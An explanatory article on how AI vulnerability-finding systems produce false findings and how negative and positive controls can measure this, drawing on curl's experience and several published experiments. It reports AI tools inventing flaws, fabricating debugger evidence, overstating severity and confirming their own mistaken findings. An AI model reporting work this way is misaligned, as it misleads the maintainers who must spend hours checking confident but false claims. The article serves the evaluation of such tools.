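# Negative controls and benchmark gates for AI vulnerability-discovery systems

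## What does an AI vulnerability-discovery system do, and how can its findings be wrong?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software's makers meant to prevent. The curl project's public notice *CVE-2026-8926* (2026) describes one in curl, a free program and code library that moves data to and from internet servers. curl can look up a user's password in a file on that user's machine. When the file had no entry for the user named in a web address, curl could use a different user's password for the same server.

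People have long searched for such flaws by reading code, by running static analysers (programs that scan source code for suspicious patterns) and by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it misbehave. They now also use large language models. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on more than 50,000 sources, traces how quickly the models' role grew. In 2024 they mostly carried out single steps that people had laid out for them, such as drafting a fix for a scanner's alert. By mid-2025 some systems could find and prove real vulnerabilities in a body of code without human intervention.

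The systems also produce wrong reports, and a wrong report can take its recipient as much time to assess as a right one. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, says in his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that the project's maintainers need hours to days to judge a single report. According to Lbath and colleagues, the share of reports that are confirmed ranges from about 5% of those curl received in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, a maker of encryption software.

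### From code to report

A discovery system consists of a model and a harness, the ordinary code that gives the model tools, runs its steps and collects its output. Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, has described the stages of its system, and other systems follow much the same order.

The run starts with reconnaissance, in which several agents (copies of the model, each working on its own task) read the code and describe how the software fits together. Agents called hunters then each look for one class of attack. A hunter might find a function that copies a file name of any length into a 256-byte space, so a longer name would overwrite adjacent memory. If the target is a running program, the system sends it requests and examines the responses. Either way, the result is a candidate, a suspected vulnerability that nobody has checked yet.

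Next, other agents act as validators and try to disprove each candidate. The best evidence a system can produce at this point is a proof of vulnerability, which is an input or procedure that triggers the flaw when run. In this example, it is a file with a 300-character name and the crash that follows. Cloudflare's first version also ran a mechanical check on the results file, but it checked only the format, so a false result in the right format would pass. The later version mechanically checks the line numbers and functions that each finding cites. Finally, an agent that took no part in the earlier work compares every finding with the source code again. The candidates that survive become findings, which the system reports as vulnerabilities. Cloudflare saw a single run catch only about half of the bugs that several runs caught together.

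A written finding has a fairly standard form. In the format Anthropic documents for its scanning product, Claude Security, the model gives the severity, the category, the file and lines concerned, its evidence, how an attacker would reach the flaw, and its reasons for believing the finding. Three kinds of label are common. A CVE number is a public serial number for one vulnerability, such as CVE-2026-8926 for the password leak. A CWE category is a numbered type of weakness, and the password leak falls under CWE-522, "Insufficiently Protected Credentials". A CVSS score rates severity from 0 to 10 using a formula that includes factors such as how hard the attack is. OSV's *CVE-2024-6874* (2024), a database entry for an older curl flaw, lists a score of 3.1, which is low.

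None of these labels shows by itself that a finding is right. curl issues its own CVE numbers, and Stenberg's *a CVE dispute* (2026) explains that the team decides whether a report describes a security problem before grading it. The grades are LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH and CRITICAL. curl assigns no CVSS scores because its maintainers "don't believe in CVSS scoring" (Stenberg, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026).

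### Counting the errors

Suppose a tester gives a tool 100 pieces of code after confirming that 20 contain a vulnerability and 80 do not.

| | Tool reports a vulnerability | Tool reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable cases | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Safe cases | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The 8 are false positives, reports of a vulnerability where there is none. The 4 are false negatives, real vulnerabilities that the tool missed. Dividing by the right totals gives the usual measures:

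- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe cases that the tool flags: 8 of 80, or 10%.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of real vulnerabilities that the tool misses: 4 of 20, or 20%.
- Recall is the share of real vulnerabilities that the tool finds: 16 of 20, or 80%, which is always one minus the FNR.
- Precision is the share of the tool's findings that are real: 16 of 24, or about 67%.

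The false positive rate (FPR) differs from the share of findings that are false. This tool wrongly flags one safe case in ten, yet a third of its findings are false, and that share grows as real flaws become rarer.

Outside a prepared test, most of the table cannot be filled in. A maintainer who receives the 24 findings can check them and calculate the precision, but has no record of the 4 misses or the 72 cases where the system correctly reported nothing. Lbath and colleagues therefore measure correctness as precision, reasoning that a recipient can check every delivered result, while nobody knows what a system missed in real software. Anyone who wants to measure the FPR or recall must first assemble cases with known answers.

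### How a finding can be wrong

The most basic error is reporting a flaw that does not exist. In his talk, Stenberg examined one such report, which blamed a function that was not in curl, claimed a crash that did not happen, and offered a made-up debugger session as evidence. Curl received so many reports like this that it stopped paying rewards for reports on February 1, 2026. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although by then every report to curl involved AI to some extent. Subtler errors of this kind still occur. One finding that Anthropic sent to curl in November 2026 had the issue exactly backwards, and the patch proposed with it would have created the vulnerability that the finding warned about.

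Other findings describe risky code correctly but miss the protection that blocks the attack. curl's code has many such protections, including size limits on its growing memory buffers, a maximum on every number it parses and a 64-kilobyte limit on lines in some protocols. A model that reads one copying function but not the limit enforced before it will report an overflow that no attacker's input can cause.

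A finding can also describe behaviour that the software's developers chose and documented. If a library's documentation warns programmers to check a value before passing it in, a finding that unchecked values cause trouble is true, but the documentation already covers it.

A finding may also describe a real bug that gives an attacker nothing. This is now the main difficulty at curl. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg complains that models build bizarre combinations of options that no real application is likely to use, or that fail every time, so that any programmer would notice at once. He says human reporters also have trouble telling such bugs from vulnerabilities.

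A reported vulnerability can be real but rated too severe. Anthropic acknowledges that its scanner's reports can overstate severity or be wrong about a project's security assumptions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Stenberg says it is basically unheard of for a reporter to understate a problem, so severity errors tend to be overestimates.

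The hardest error to spot from a written report is evidence that comes from the test setup rather than the target. The proof can run and produce a real crash even though the target is sound. To prove a flaw in a library, a model usually has to write a small program that calls it, and the bug that causes the crash may be in that program. The model may also switch off a safety setting to get the attack working, or run everything with administrator rights and then report gaining them.

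Duplicate findings describe real flaws but repeat known issues or other findings, so they inflate totals. Help Net Security reported that penetration testers assessed 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version of Anthropic's scanner and judged 11 to be duplicates and only one to be invalid.

### curl and the Mythos report

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at finding security flaws that it gave access only to selected partners. Stenberg was due to get access through the Linux Foundation, but this stalled, and someone who already had access scanned curl for him. The report he received on May 6 covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities".

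Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes what happened next. He found the word "confirmed" a little amusing, since only the AI had confirmed anything. According to the method note he quotes, the model verified its findings by inspecting the source code again. curl's security team spent a number of hours on the five findings. Three described shortcomings already covered in curl's documentation, and a fourth was "just a bug". The team accepted the fifth as a vulnerability of severity LOW, with a fix due in the June release.

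By the definitions above, four of the five findings were false positives, so the precision was 20%. Because the sample is so small, the exact 95% confidence interval for the precision runs from under 1% to about 72%. The report also contained about twenty bugs that the model had classed as non-vulnerabilities. Stenberg found barely any false positives among them and praised the explanations. The model was good at finding bugs but much worse at judging whether they mattered for security.

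Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing", because he saw no evidence that the issues it found were more advanced than those found by earlier AI tools. He acknowledged that it might do better on other code, and that the earlier tools had had easier bugs to find. He also said that AI-powered analysers are significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional analyser, and that a project that doesn't use them gives attackers time to find what it has missed. By then, AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, and probably to a dozen or more published vulnerabilities.

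A later finding in curl went beyond the May result. In October, curl released a version early to fix a HIGH-severity flaw, only its third since 2021. In his weekly letter of November 14, 2026, Stenberg credits Anthropic with finding and reporting the recent HIGH flaw. He says this is why curl joined OSS Scanner, the free service through which Anthropic sends AI-generated findings to open-source projects without human review.

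The first delivery from that service contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated MEDIUM and the rest LOW. According to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers found that 5 were vulnerabilities, all LOW, including the one first rated MEDIUM. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, 3 were not bugs, and one had things backwards. Stenberg considered the reports high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

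The precision of this batch is 11% if only vulnerabilities count as correct findings, and 91% (41 of 45) if any real defect counts. The second figure is close to the 94.2% on the disclosure dashboard of Anthropic (2026), where outside security firms had upheld 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the bug is real, even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because it lies outside what the project tries to defend against or in code that is not normally reachable. curl's maintainers would probably classify many of those as "just a bug". The comparison is rough, since the firms gave priority to severe findings across hundreds of projects, while curl is among the most heavily checked programs in its language and had recently raised its threshold for a LOW severity rating. Still, a good part of the gap between 94% and 11% seems to come from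 different definitions of "real", and readers can learn little from a precision figure unless its author says who judged the findings and by which definition.

At curl all of this sorting fell on the people who received the reports. Three devices let the builders and testers of a system do some of it beforehand:

- A negative control is a case that the tester knows or strongly believes to lack the flaw, on which a sound tool should report nothing.
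- A finding gate is a check that each candidate must pass before the system reports it.
- A benchmark gate is a scored test that a whole system must pass before anyone deploys it, updates it or believes its results.

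## Why are so many confident findings false?

Most code contains no vulnerability, so even a tool that rarely misjudges a piece of code can be wrong in most of its reports. Language models can also write a convincing report about a flaw that does not exist, and when asked to check it, they often make the same mistake again.

### The arithmetic of rare flaws

The example tool in the previous section had a precision of 67%, but the tester had made one case in five vulnerable. Vulnerabilities are far rarer in real software. Suppose the same tool examines 10,000 functions (the named blocks of code that make up a program), of which 10 are vulnerable. It finds 8 of the 10, but it also flags 10% of the 9,990 safe functions, which adds 999 false positives. Its precision drops to under 1% because so few of the functions are vulnerable.

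Three numbers determine precision: the recall r, the false positive rate f and the base rate p, which is the share of all examined cases that really are vulnerable. Of all the cases, a fraction r·p are vulnerable and flagged, and a fraction f·(1 − p) are safe and flagged. Precision is the first fraction divided by the sum of both:

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

A better tool, with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 5%, does not do much better on the same 10,000 functions. It makes 9 true findings and about 500 false ones, a precision of 1.8%. Someone checking its findings would get through about 56 of them for each real vulnerability. Raising the recall to a perfect 100% would only bring precision to 2.0%. Lowering the FPR does far more:

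| FPR | True findings | False findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 9 | about 100 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 1 | 90% |

In an August 2025 talk, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt compared AI agents' search for vulnerabilities to testing for a rare disease. He works at XBOW, a company whose agents attack software to find its flaws. If one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test for it is right 99% of the time for sick and healthy people alike, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Vulnerabilities are rare too, he said, so a test for them has to be extremely accurate or almost every positive result will be false.

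The formula simplifies what an agent does, because an agent follows leads rather than judging every function. Its base rate is the share of its leads that are real, and good reconnaissance can raise that share well above one in a thousand. The formula also implies that a tool's precision should fall as a project gets cleaner, because every fix lowers p. This may partly explain why scanners do worse on curl than on less heavily checked code.

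### Plausible reports and second opinions

A second check can remove most false findings if it doesn't repeat the first check's errors. Suppose the tool with 90% recall and a 5% FPR rechecked its 509 findings, and its second verdicts were independent of its first. It would keep about 8 of the 9 true findings and only 25 of the 500 false ones, raising precision from 1.8% to about 24%. A third independent check would raise it to about 85%. But if the second check upheld 80% of the false findings, precision would still be only 2%.

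A model that checks its own finding will probably repeat its mistake. If it flagged a safe function because something about the code looked dangerous, the code will look the same on a second reading. The report gives little help in spotting the error, because a model can fill in the severity, file and line, attack path and impact whether or not the flaw exists. A human reporter who supplied that much detail had usually done some work first. Stenberg describes the early AI reports to curl as having a "confident tone" and "zero substance".

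A model that can run commands can still report false findings. Dolan-Gavitt showed an agent that seemed to have confirmed a vulnerability by reading a password file, but because of a quoting mistake in its command, it was reading its own password file. He said that asking a model whether a vulnerability is real gave very high false positive rates, and that models could not yet be trusted to validate their own findings. He said this might change, since Google and OpenAI had just won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad with models that checked their own work.

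Several experiments have measured how much a second opinion adds, although none of them used security flaws. In *When Does a Second Model Help*, Song (2026) gave AI reviewers 30 pieces of code and text that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with 150 errors planted in them. Two reviews by Opus 4.6, each in a fresh session, together caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair. Song's main comparison concerns missed errors, but he also cites his earlier experiment in which a second round of review by the same model produced 62% more false positives without finding more errors. The newer paper does not rely on that result.

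A different model is not fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more often on their errors. According to Song, pairs of models in one of the paper's datasets chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Chance alone would give 33% on questions with three wrong options. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a test on legal questions, the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

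These are multiple-choice tests, where a wrong answer can take only a few forms. Two models that invent a vulnerability from scratch can differ in more ways, so they may well agree less often. Code that merely looks dangerous is more like the attractive wrong option on a test, and several agents can all report the same nonexistent flaw in it.

### Measured rates

For *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), researchers at the security company Semgrep ran two coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and Codex with o4-mini, on 11 open-source Python web applications totaling more than 800,000 lines of code. They asked the agents to find one type of vulnerability at a time, then checked all 445 findings by hand and tested most of the plausible ones on the running applications.

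| Type of vulnerability | What it lets an attacker do | Claude Code: real / reported | Codex: real / reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication bypass | Use a function without the required login or permission | 6 / 58 | 5 / 37 |
| Insecure direct object reference | Open another user's record by changing an identifier | 13 / 59 | 0 / 5 |
| Path traversal | Reach files outside the intended folder | 5 / 36 | 8 / 17 |
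| SQL injection | Run their own commands on the database | 2 / 38 | 0 / 5 |
| Server-side request forgery | Make the server send requests to addresses they choose | 8 / 65 | 8 / 23 |
| Cross-site scripting | Run their own script in another user's browser | 12 / 74 | 0 / 28 |
| Total | | 46 / 330 (14%) | 21 / 115 (18%) |

Semgrep calls the 14% and 18% figures "true positive rates", but in the terms used here they are precision. The study could not measure recall, as is usual with real software.

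Both agents did badly on SQL injection and cross-site scripting, where the reviewer has to follow a user's input through several files and notice any step that makes it harmless. Claude Code often suggested protecting database queries that were already safe. It did best on insecure direct object references, but mainly because of one application, where all 10 of its findings were real. Only 3 of its 49 findings in the other ten applications were real. A difference in base rates could explain this gap if the developers of the one application left out permission checks throughout, though Semgrep does not say so.

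The prompt probably added to the false findings. It told the agent that someone had already reported "several" vulnerabilities of the given type and asked it to find all of them and explain why they were real. An agent that answered "none" would have contradicted its user. Results also varied between identical runs, with three runs on one application giving 3, 6 and 11 findings.

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (May 2025), vulnerability researcher Sean Heelan describes testing OpenAI's o3 on a flaw he had found by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The flaw let the kernel keep using a piece of memory after releasing it. Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code that included the flaw, asked it to look for flaws of this type, and told it to prefer reporting nothing over reporting a false positive. He had not tested whether that last instruction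 helped.

Heelan ran the same request 100 times on code that contained a known flaw. In 8 runs o3 found the flaw, and in 66 it concluded that there was no bug. Heelan counted another 28 reports as false positives (his figures add up to 102), so about 22% of the reports of a flaw were right. A majority vote would have failed here too, because most runs concluded that there was no bug.

When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, it found the known flaw in 1 run out of 100. But the output also described a similar flaw he had not known about, which proved real and became CVE-2025-37899. He put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50, which is close to the 1.8% in the worked example. He still thought the model was good enough to use on real problems. A researcher who finds a new Linux kernel vulnerability by reading 50 reports may well agree, but a maintainer who receives those reports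 unasked may not.

Newer models have since replaced Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, and some later results are much better. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared five specialised AI tools, two general agents (Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6) and four traditional analysers on 24 open-source projects. They sampled 6,442 warnings and judged 5,896 (92%) false, using Codex to label most of them and checking samples by hand. The 92% pools all the tools, including the traditional ones, so tools that raise more warnings have more weight. The best results were false shares of 9% on C and C++ code and 32% on Java.

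Li and colleagues also sorted the false warnings by cause. The largest group, 3,734 warnings, came from misclassifying a point in the program, such as treating harmless data as something an attacker controls. In another 861 cases, the tool failed to track what happened in other functions, which might contain a protection.

Higher figures come from companies reporting on their own systems. Anthropic reports 90.6% for Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing Claude Mythos Preview with selected partners. According to AISLE (2026), a security company that uses AI to search code, curl's maintainers accepted 28 of the 29 findings it sent them in August, and 24 of those became published vulnerabilities. This is stronger evidence than a company's own count because the maintainers judged the findings, and curl's code had already been heavily checked. But the result reflects the work of AISLE's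 staff as well as its AI. In the same announcement, Stenberg praises the findings as accurate and "backed up by a team of skilled humans", who could have removed false findings before curl saw them.

The rate is lower for reports that anyone can submit. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) reported in April that 15–16% of curl's reports proved to be vulnerabilities, up from about 5% in 2025. The April rate was equal to or slightly higher than the rate in 2024, before AI reports became common, so human reporters had also been wrong about vulnerabilities most of the time.

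### What false findings cost maintainers

Producing a finding has become far cheaper than checking one. In his October talk, Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes of an engineer's time for each, reviewing them came to $128,000, excluding fixes.

An outside reporter leaves the work of checking a finding to the project. curl had paid for vulnerability reports since April 2019. According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, Stenberg tried several ways to make sure that a person had researched each report. He added a question about AI use to the submission form, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Shaming them in public helped a little. The project then stopped paying for reports.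 *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) gives January 31, 2026 as the official end date and calls the decision "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting".

In March 2026, HackerOne, a company that handles vulnerability reports and rewards for other organisations, stopped taking submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012 for flaws in widely used open-source software. As quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, HackerOne said that AI was expanding the discovery of vulnerabilities and had changed the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. It gave this as its reason, rather than false reports. The programme had spent 80% of its payouts on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them.

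Maintainers' complaints have since shifted in the same way. By April invented reports had largely stopped at curl, but Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. People from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. In May curl was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg wrote that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time. According to AISLE, the project temporarily stopped taking vulnerability reports in July. Since October 26 it has asked reporters to file anything below HIGH severity as a public issue, so that more people can help assess it. Stenberg attributes that change entirely to the "avalanche" of reports.

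Better reports also take longer to reject. A maintainer can dismiss a report about a nonexistent function in minutes. A report that describes a real oddity in the code, with a working demonstration, needs someone who understands how applications use that code. Stenberg says in his talk that higher-quality reports take more time. According to him, about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received in 2026 up to November described ordinary bugs, so the work often led to a useful fix even when the claim of a vulnerability was wrong.

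On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source reward programme. The company blamed a large rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Apple had already capped the number of reports a researcher could have open, after unvalidated AI findings flooded its review queue, as Ticong (2026) reported in August in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*.

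Money may explain part of the difference, since Google was still paying for reports and curl was not. It cannot explain all of it, because curl's reports improved only in March, after curl moved them from GitHub back to HackerOne. Google also did not say what it counts as "not valid". If that includes real bugs that do not threaten security, Google and curl may be receiving much the same reports.

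Large numbers of automated reports can also lead developers to change code without making it safer. *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, an article by the security consultancy SRLabs, describes a proposal to replace a standard text-copying function in OpenSC, a program for using smart cards, partly on the grounds that code scanners flag it. A commenter on a security mailing list took this as an attempt to reduce the automated reports rather than to remove a danger. SRLabs recommends that nobody start work on a finding until it comes with something that could prove it wrong, such as a small program that reproduces the problem or a failing test.

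## What is a negative control for a security tool?

A chemist who tests tap water for lead also runs purified water through the same equipment. If the purified water seems to contain lead, the glassware or the instrument is causing that result, and the tap water result means little. The purified water is a negative control, a sample that goes through the whole procedure but should show no effect. Any effect that still appears is an artefact of the procedure.

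*Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) popularised the term "negative control" in epidemiology, where researchers often have to work from records of what people happened to do. Suppose such records show that older people who get a flu vaccine are less likely to die that winter. The vaccine may protect them, or healthier people may be more likely to get it. The researchers can repeat the analysis with broken bones in place of deaths. A flu vaccine doesn't prevent falls, so if vaccinated people also break fewer bones, they were probably healthier to begin with.

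*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a valid negative control. It must have no causal link to the thing under study, and it must share the sources of bias that could distort the main result. For a security tool, this means that the control lacks the flaw but contains whatever misleads the tool in real code. An empty file meets only the first condition, because nothing in it could mislead the tool. A function that copies network data after a proper length check meets both.

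The control run also has to use the same model, prompt, tools and number of attempts. Semgrep's 2025 prompt, for example, told the agents that someone had already reported several vulnerabilities. A control run would have to use that prompt unchanged, since the prompt itself may be causing the false reports.

### The need for a positive control

A tool that never reports anything passes every negative control. Testers therefore also need positive controls, cases with a known flaw, to show that the tool and the test can detect one. OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a handbook chapter on research with health records, treats the two as parts of one method: asking questions whose answers are already known.

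The simplest positive control is a small program with planted bugs, such as the "canary" target in Anthropic's reference harness for vulnerability discovery. ("Canary" can also mean a secret string that testers plant where only a successful attack could read it.) If the system finds nothing in this program, something basic has gone wrong. Perhaps the model cannot run the program, or the harness is losing its output. Until someone fixes the problem, an empty report on a real project is no evidence that the project is free of bugs.

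One run of a positive control can mislead. In *System Over Model, Tested*, a researcher who writes as clearbluejar describes running an AI scanner over about 50 files of the FreeBSD operating system to see whether it would find a known flaw. Google's Gemma 4 31B missed the flaw because it described a length check that the code did not contain. The researcher first concluded that the model wasn't good enough, but then scanned the file containing the flaw 17 more times, and the model found the flaw every time.

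That invented length check also shows how two errors can cancel out. If the model had invented the same check while reading a safe function, it would have called the function safe and passed a negative control for a bad reason. *Negative controls*, an article on the method's caveats, describes a similar problem in epidemiology, where a control can show no effect because two biases offset each other.

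Positive controls aren't enough on their own either. *SkillSecurer* (2026) planted flaws in "skills", the packages of instructions that AI agents load, and had several models look for them. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored at least 99.4% on both of the paper's detection measures, so the planted flaws barely distinguished them. But Gemini also reported 28 findings that weren't planted flaws, Sonnet 58 and GPT-5.6 Sol 188. Some of these may be real flaws that were already in the skills, but counting how many planted flaws a model found can't show whether they are. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* raises the same objection to vendors who show that their tool can find a famous flaw after someone else has published it. The demonstration means little unless they also report how many false positives the tool produced.

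### The same program after the fix

A natural negative control for a vulnerable program is the same program after its developers have fixed the flaw. Nearly all of the code is unchanged, so a tool that reacts to the general look of a function will flag both versions.

In April 2026, Stanislav Fort, founder and chief scientist of AISLE, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could do much of what Anthropic had shown with Mythos. One of his tests used a FreeBSD function in which Mythos had found a serious flaw. The function has a 128-byte buffer, fills 32 bytes of it, and then copies in data from a network message without checking that the data fits in the remaining 96. Fort gave the function to eight models, and all eight found the flaw.

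After he published this, a reader named Chase Brower gave the fixed function to one of the models, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this "a very fair test" and ran both versions through his models, three times each. Six of them have complete results:

| Model | Flagged the vulnerable version | Flagged the fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
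| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The last three models gave the same verdict in every run, whether or not the flaw was there, so their verdicts were no help in deciding whether the code was vulnerable. Their explanations were better for the vulnerable version, where they identified the right copy operation and worked out how much space was left. For the fixed version, they most often argued that a negative length could pass the new check. That is impossible because FreeBSD stores the length as a type that cannot be negative.

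Fort thinks his prompt probably pushed the models towards finding something. His test, run in the spring of 2026, also gave small or inexpensive models a single request with no tools. The 12 of 18 is therefore a poor guide to what a strong agent would do now, but it does change how much weight the original eight out of eight deserves.

For *System Over Model*, a follow-up the same month, Fort built a simple scanner that gave the models the whole 1,653-line file and then reviewed each candidate in several rounds. Three of the six models were new. This time 17 of 18 runs on the fixed file raised no false alarms, but only 13 of 18 runs on the vulnerable file found the flaw. GPT-OSS-20b went from three false alarms to none and from three detections to two. Without the vulnerable file as a positive control, the test would have shown the drop in false alarms but not the missed detections.

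"Clean" here meant that the scanner reported nothing related to that particular flaw, so false findings elsewhere in the file did not count. A rerun by clearbluejar suggests how many false findings this definition can miss. Of five models that ran locally, four distinguished the vulnerable code from the fixed code. The fifth, the same Gemma model, flagged the fix once but cleared it in all six repeat runs. Yet when that model scanned the 50 files in the surrounding directory, it produced 30 accepted findings. Clearbluejar checked all of them against the source and found only one real defect, a precision of 3%, and that defect wasn't the known flaw.

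This control shows whether a tool detects one particular repair. It also helps check individual findings, because a proof of vulnerability that still works on the fixed program probably triggers something else.

### Safe code that looks dangerous

The fixed version of a vulnerable function is one type of hard negative, a safe case that closely resembles a vulnerable one. *The impact of hard and easy negative training data on vulnerability prediction* (2024), by Al Debeyan, Madeyski and colleagues, compared fixed versions with easy negatives, which are randomly chosen methods (Java functions) with no known flaw. Many of these only return a stored value. The choice between the two types significantly changed how well a model appeared to perform. One earlier evaluation cited in the paper used a whole project with 26,366 safe methods, of which only 45 were fixed versions of vulnerable ones. A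 tool could get a very low false positive rate there by marking trivial code as safe.

They studied trained classifiers rather than today's agents, but the sampling problem is the same. Sampling can also bias results in the opposite direction. An FPR measured only on hard negatives will be too high for a whole project, because most of a project is code that no tool would flag.

A tester can also write a lookalike from scratch. Fort used one from OWASP, a web security non-profit. The short Java program puts the word "safe", the user's input and the word "moresafe" in a list, in that order. It then removes the first value and pastes the second of the remaining two into a database query. Pasting text into a query is the classic sign of SQL injection, but here the pasted text is always "moresafe", so the user's input never reaches the query.

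Fort tried this on more than 25 models, mostly in 2025. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 got it right every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several others confidently picked the wrong item from the list, though Claude Opus 4.6 later got it right. The results differed from those of the FreeBSD test. GPT-OSS-120b failed here despite being the only model with a perfect record on the FreeBSD test, while DeepSeek R1 passed despite flagging the fixed FreeBSD function every time. One type of negative control is evidently a poor substitute for another.

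Some of the answers were hard to score. o3 called the code "Safe by accident; one refactor and you are vulnerable", which is a fair warning to a developer but could count as a flag under a strict rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the list correctly but opened its answer by reporting a critical SQL injection, and Fort marked it as borderline. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to state in advance what they will count as a null result. Testers of security tools should likewise decide beforehand whether a note about fragile code counts as a false alarm.

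Fort also points out that this code is almost certainly in the models' training data, so a pass might be partly memory.

### The same code behind a protection

Another kind of control leaves the risky function unchanged but blocks the attack earlier in the program. The tester might add a check to the code that calls the FreeBSD function, rejecting anything longer than 96 bytes. A tool that reads one function at a time will miss this check and flag the function anyway. Li and colleagues identified this as one cause of false warnings.

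These cases are easy to mislabel. FreeBSD already defines a 400-byte limit for the field, but only 96 bytes of space are left, so a 400-byte field would overrun it by 304 bytes, as noted in Kimi K2's answer. A tester who saw only the limit might conclude that the original function was safe. Before using such a case as a control, the tester has to show that the limit is small enough to prevent an overrun and that no other route to the function bypasses the limit.

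Maintainers could also disagree about the verdict. A function with no check of its own becomes vulnerable as soon as a programmer calls it from somewhere new, and some maintainers would want to know that. Others would treat it as documented behaviour, like three of the five Mythos findings at curl.

### An update that fixed nothing

The controls so far test whether a tool can recognise safe code. David and Gervais (2026), in *Patch2Vuln*, tested whether an agent can recognise a harmless change. When a Linux distribution ships a security update, anyone can compare the old and new programs and try to work out which flaw the update removed. Their agent did this with only the compiled programs, without source code, security notices or web access.

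Ordinary software first compared the two versions, listed the changed functions and ranked them by how much the changes looked like security fixes. Then the agent, running on GPT-5.5, wrote a preliminary analysis, chose test inputs to run on both versions, and wrote a final report. David and Gervais checked the reports against the real source changes, which the agent never saw.

They used 25 pairs of packages from Ubuntu. Twenty were security updates, and five were negative controls in which they expected no security fix.

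| | Security updates | Negative controls |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 20 | 5 |
| Changed functions in total | 1,410 | 1,050 |
| Agent located the function with the fix | 10 | none to locate |
| Correct label for the type of flaw | 11 | 5 (all "unknown") |
| A test input made the two versions behave differently | 2 | 0 |

Succeeding on half of the security updates is a modest result, but in seven of the ten misses the agent never received the right function's code. In six of those, the function was not on the candidate list, and in the seventh it was listed but its code was not passed on. No run produced a crash or other proof of memory corruption.

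The agent made no false claims on the controls. David and Gervais had worried that an agent might invent a vulnerability just because a package had a familiar name or because something had changed. Three of the controls tested this properly because they contained changes the agent could have used to support a false claim. They were maintenance updates or rebuilds of the libraries WebP, OpenJPEG and zlib, with 727, 303 and 20 changed functions respectively.

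The other two controls were much easier because the old and new programs were byte-for-byte identical. The comparison found no changed functions and gave the agent no candidates. These pairs can show that the pipeline doesn't report differences where none exist, but they barely test the agent's judgement.

The agent could choose from six types of flaw or "unknown", with no option for "no vulnerability". It also answered "unknown" for at least 8 of the 20 security updates, including some where it had found the right function. An agent that answered "unknown" 40% of the time regardless of the input would pass all three of the harder controls about 6% of the time. The agent's result on those controls is probably better than luck, but the agent was also cautious about real fixes.

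### Sham inputs and baseline requests

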